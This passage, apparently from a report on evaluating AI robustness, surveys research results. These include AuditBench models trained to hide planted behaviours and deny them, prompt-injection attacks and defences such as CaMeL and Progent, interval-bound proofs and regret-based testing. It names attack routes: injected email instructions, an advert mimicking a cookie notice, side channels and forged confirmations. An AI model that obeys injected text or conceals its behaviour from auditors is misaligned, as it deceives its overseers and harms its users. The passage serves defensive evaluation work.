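Software engineers already test their checks this way. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes automatic checks on the work of AI agents that write verified software, which the researchers tested with defects intended to win approval for false claims. The checks stopped all five false proofs and all 39 defects in a translation step, but accepted all seven tests that could never fail and all three defects that put the verdict in trusted input-output code. Across six kinds of defect, they accepted 14 of 61, but that average is misleading because they caught every defect of some kinds and none of others. The repaired checks stopped all 14, but a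 fair test of the repairs would need new defects.

The most extensive published use of this method with language models looks for hidden behaviour instead of security flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models by giving Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and then training it not to confess. A language-model agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% using its best tool, in which another model writes many openings for the target to continue.

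How the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tools. The investigator's average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and received the milder training against confession. It was 22.2% on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. With those rates, the formula would reduce a 50% suspicion to 33% and 44% respectively. Even these reductions are generous, because the investigator always makes ten guesses, and in a real audit somebody would have to check them all.

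The evaluator also has to confirm that the planted weakness works. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a screening of 13 AuditBench models, of which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unmodified model did. If the six that failed had no behaviour to find, a perfect investigator would have scored 54% on the full set.

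Recall also depends on the whole attack set-up, including the model, the tools and the instructions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a test program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws, plus harmless code designed to cause false alarms. The researchers switched off the hand-written parts of their flaw-finding system to see how much the language model found by itself. An evaluator who changes any part of the set-up should therefore measure recall again.

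Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a weakness changes a small, recognisable part of a model, while a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse. In software, *GraftyVul* (2026) observes that planted flaws often sit in artificial code and may lack the complexity of real ones. It therefore transplants flaws found in commercial software into open-source projects.

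Evaluators can also plant only weaknesses they can think of, which would have excluded KataGo's trouble with large rings of stones. To address this, they can test a new attacker on an old version of the system with a natural weakness that the developer later fixed, provided the attacker has not learned about that weakness from published work.

Low recall is therefore more informative than high recall. An attacker that misses half of a set of fairly obvious planted faults is not thorough enough to support a strong claim, but even one that finds them all may still miss subtler faults.

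### Proving an upper bound

For some systems, a calculation can cover every attacker in a class without running any of them. Interval bounds do this by replacing each number in a neural network with a range that is certain to contain it.

Suppose a robot has two distance readings, 0.5 and 0.3, and an attacker can shift each by up to 0.1. The network adds the readings, subtracts the second from the first, and then outputs the sum minus the difference. The robot brakes if the output is above 0.1.

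| Quantity | No attack | Interval bound | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Second reading | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The lowest possible output in the calculation is the lowest sum minus the highest difference, or 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. That is above 0.1, so these few lines of arithmetic prove that none of the infinitely many attackers in this class can stop the robot from braking.

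The bound is looser than it needs to be because the lowest sum requires a first reading of 0.4 and the highest difference requires a first reading of 0.6, and the reading cannot have both values at once. If the robot braked only above 0.3, it would still always brake, but interval bounds could not prove it, so a failed proof is not evidence of a weakness. In a deep network this looseness can build up from layer to layer, and more elaborate methods such as CROWN try to keep the ranges tighter.

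These bounds cover one decision from one set of true readings. To support a claim about a whole walk, an evaluator would also have to track how each altered step changes the robot's position and later readings. Andam and colleagues use such bounds in Advis to approximate the worst action an attacker could cause at each step. Advis still estimates the total reward from sampled episodes, so the bounds guide training but don't prove a limit on the harm.

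Open-ended language is much harder to cover. A limit of 0.1 on a sensor reading defines a small range of numbers, but an attacker who writes an email can replace every word. A bound that covered every possible email would usually be too loose to rule anything out. The evaluator would also need a formula for harm, and nobody has one that captures whether an answer deceives a user or helps a criminal. Bengio and colleagues note that proofs about a model's behaviour assume the test setting matches real use. They also note that current methods do not scale to large models.

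A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* considers a backdoor that the software's specification permits. The automatic checks would not stop it, so human reviewers would have to notice the problem in the specification.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Developers can sometimes bound the harm without proving anything about the model. If ordinary program code limits an agent to four payments a day of at most $50 each, no hidden instruction can cost the owner more than $200 a day in payments. This bound holds no matter how easily the model is fooled, provided the code works and the attacker has no way around it.

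*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) shows in a small experiment why it matters how a set-up achieves a good result. One set-up combined a prompt telling the model to ignore outside instructions with a keyword filter. The other required a confirmation recorded by the platform before any high-risk action, and checked the action's details against fixed rules. No attack succeeded against either, but the first also blocked all 20 legitimate tasks.

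Yin then ran seven rounds of adaptive attacks against the prompt and the confirmation rule separately, and both again stopped every attack. With the confirmation rule, the model tried to take the attacker's action in 83.3% of cases, and the code blocked it each time. With the prompt, the model tried in 36.7% of cases, and safety depended on the model's behaviour. Yin expected a stronger attack to break the prompt but did not find one. The confirmation rule also has a weak point in the record it relies on. In an earlier test of a similar defence, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time when 10% of the confirmations were forged.

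CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this idea to a whole agent. Suppose a user asks it to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program: open the email, extract the address, send the report.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
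3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks those labels against a security policy.

If Bob's email contains an instruction to delete all files, the privileged model never receives it, and the program has no step for deleting files. The email could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Only the policy check can catch that, for example by blocking a private report from being sent to a stranger.

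*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL, in its original evaluation on AgentDojo, completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. Running two models and an interpreter also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

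Researchers who built competing systems found a much larger loss of usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. In *Kairos* (2026), 0.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed 37.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 72.0% for an undefended agent. The size of the loss is uncertain because both teams had a reason to want CaMeL to do poorly, and they used different models and adaptations.

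CaMeL's policies may explain much of its low task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks on, but that with the checks off it did about as well as the paper's own agent. Some tasks require sending data where no secure policy would allow. Asking the user to approve exceptions would let CaMeL complete some of these tasks, but a user who sees many requests may stop reading them.

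CaMeL also leaves some attacks open. Its designers demonstrated side channels, in which private data leaks indirectly through what the program does. If a user pastes in an attacker's text, the system treats it as trusted, like the user's own words. An injection that only makes the agent give its user false information may not require any forbidden action.

The remaining risks grow when an agent works by looking at a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the privileged model writes a plan with branches for everything that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could not add a step to the plan but could influence which branch the agent took. In one attack, an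 advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it, following its plan for closing such notices. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a policy to check.

A system that uses only part of CaMeL's design may not get the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tests a CaMeL-style check on an agent's shell commands and finds no measurable drop in successful attacks. The researchers limit that conclusion to their own adaptation, which did not include the full CaMeL system.

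Protection by design still needs adversarial testing, but the attacker only has to look for errors in the labels, the policy or the enforcing code, rather than for every way to fool the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* reports a small test of this kind on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed against Progent did no better, at 2.6%. The test used one attack template and a weak model, so it supports a claim about that attacker only.

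### When the worst case is the wrong standard

Proofs and restrictive designs are demanding, and many decisions don't need them. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, argue that real attackers are often far from the worst case. To falsify a robot's readings, an attacker may have to break through its sensors' protections, and may succeed only briefly. Even an attacker with full access would find the strongest attack hard to learn. A robot trained for the worst case may also be too cautious when it faces a weaker attack or none.

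Suppose a fast gait earns 100 points without an attack and 10 under attack, while a careful gait earns 60 and 50. The careful gait is better by the worst-case standard, but the fast one earns more on average if attacks occur in fewer than half of episodes. If attacks occur in 5% of episodes, the fast gait averages 95.5 points and the careful one 59.5.

Liu and colleagues propose measuring regret instead. Regret is how much less reward the system earned over a series of episodes than the best single policy would have earned against the same attackers. To keep regret low, they train several policies and shift towards whichever is doing best. On a two-legged walking task, their system of five policies scored 6,319 points without an attack and 5,803 under PA-AD, the strongest attack they used. WocaR, a system trained for the worst case, scored 4,156 and 2,722. The gains were smaller on other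 robots, and in one test WocaR did better.

These results show that a system can resist strong attacks without giving up ordinary performance. But the robot may need up to 800 episodes to identify its best policy against a new attacker, which is too slow if the first successful attack could empty a bank account. Liu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee low regret in every problem of this kind. They too measured performance under attack using trained attackers, so a better attacker might lower their scores.

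The average in the example above is also a poor guide if the attacker chooses when to strike. An attacker who strikes in only 5% of episodes may pick those in which a fall does the most damage. An average is reasonable when failures are frequent, minor and reversible, but a bank deciding whether to let an agent move customers' money needs a firmer limit on the loss.

Testing with one trained attacker can also distinguish between systems that would score the same against an unlimited worst case. If a persistent enough attacker can break every available model, a buyer learns more from how often the trained attacker breaks each one within 15 attempts, as long as the buyer knows that the figure applies only to that attacker and that number of attempts.

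A fixed attacker is particularly useful for comparing versions of one system. It is easy to rerun, and if the scenarios, access, budget and judge stay the same, a change in the failure rate is easier to trace to the system. If Clerk 4 failed in two of the 400 scenarios and Clerk 5 failed in 30, the company would know that something had gone wrong, even without knowing the worst case for either version. A lower failure rate is harder to interpret, because the developer may have trained the new version on that attacker's methods. Before calling the new version safer, the company should also train a new attacker against each version with the same budget.
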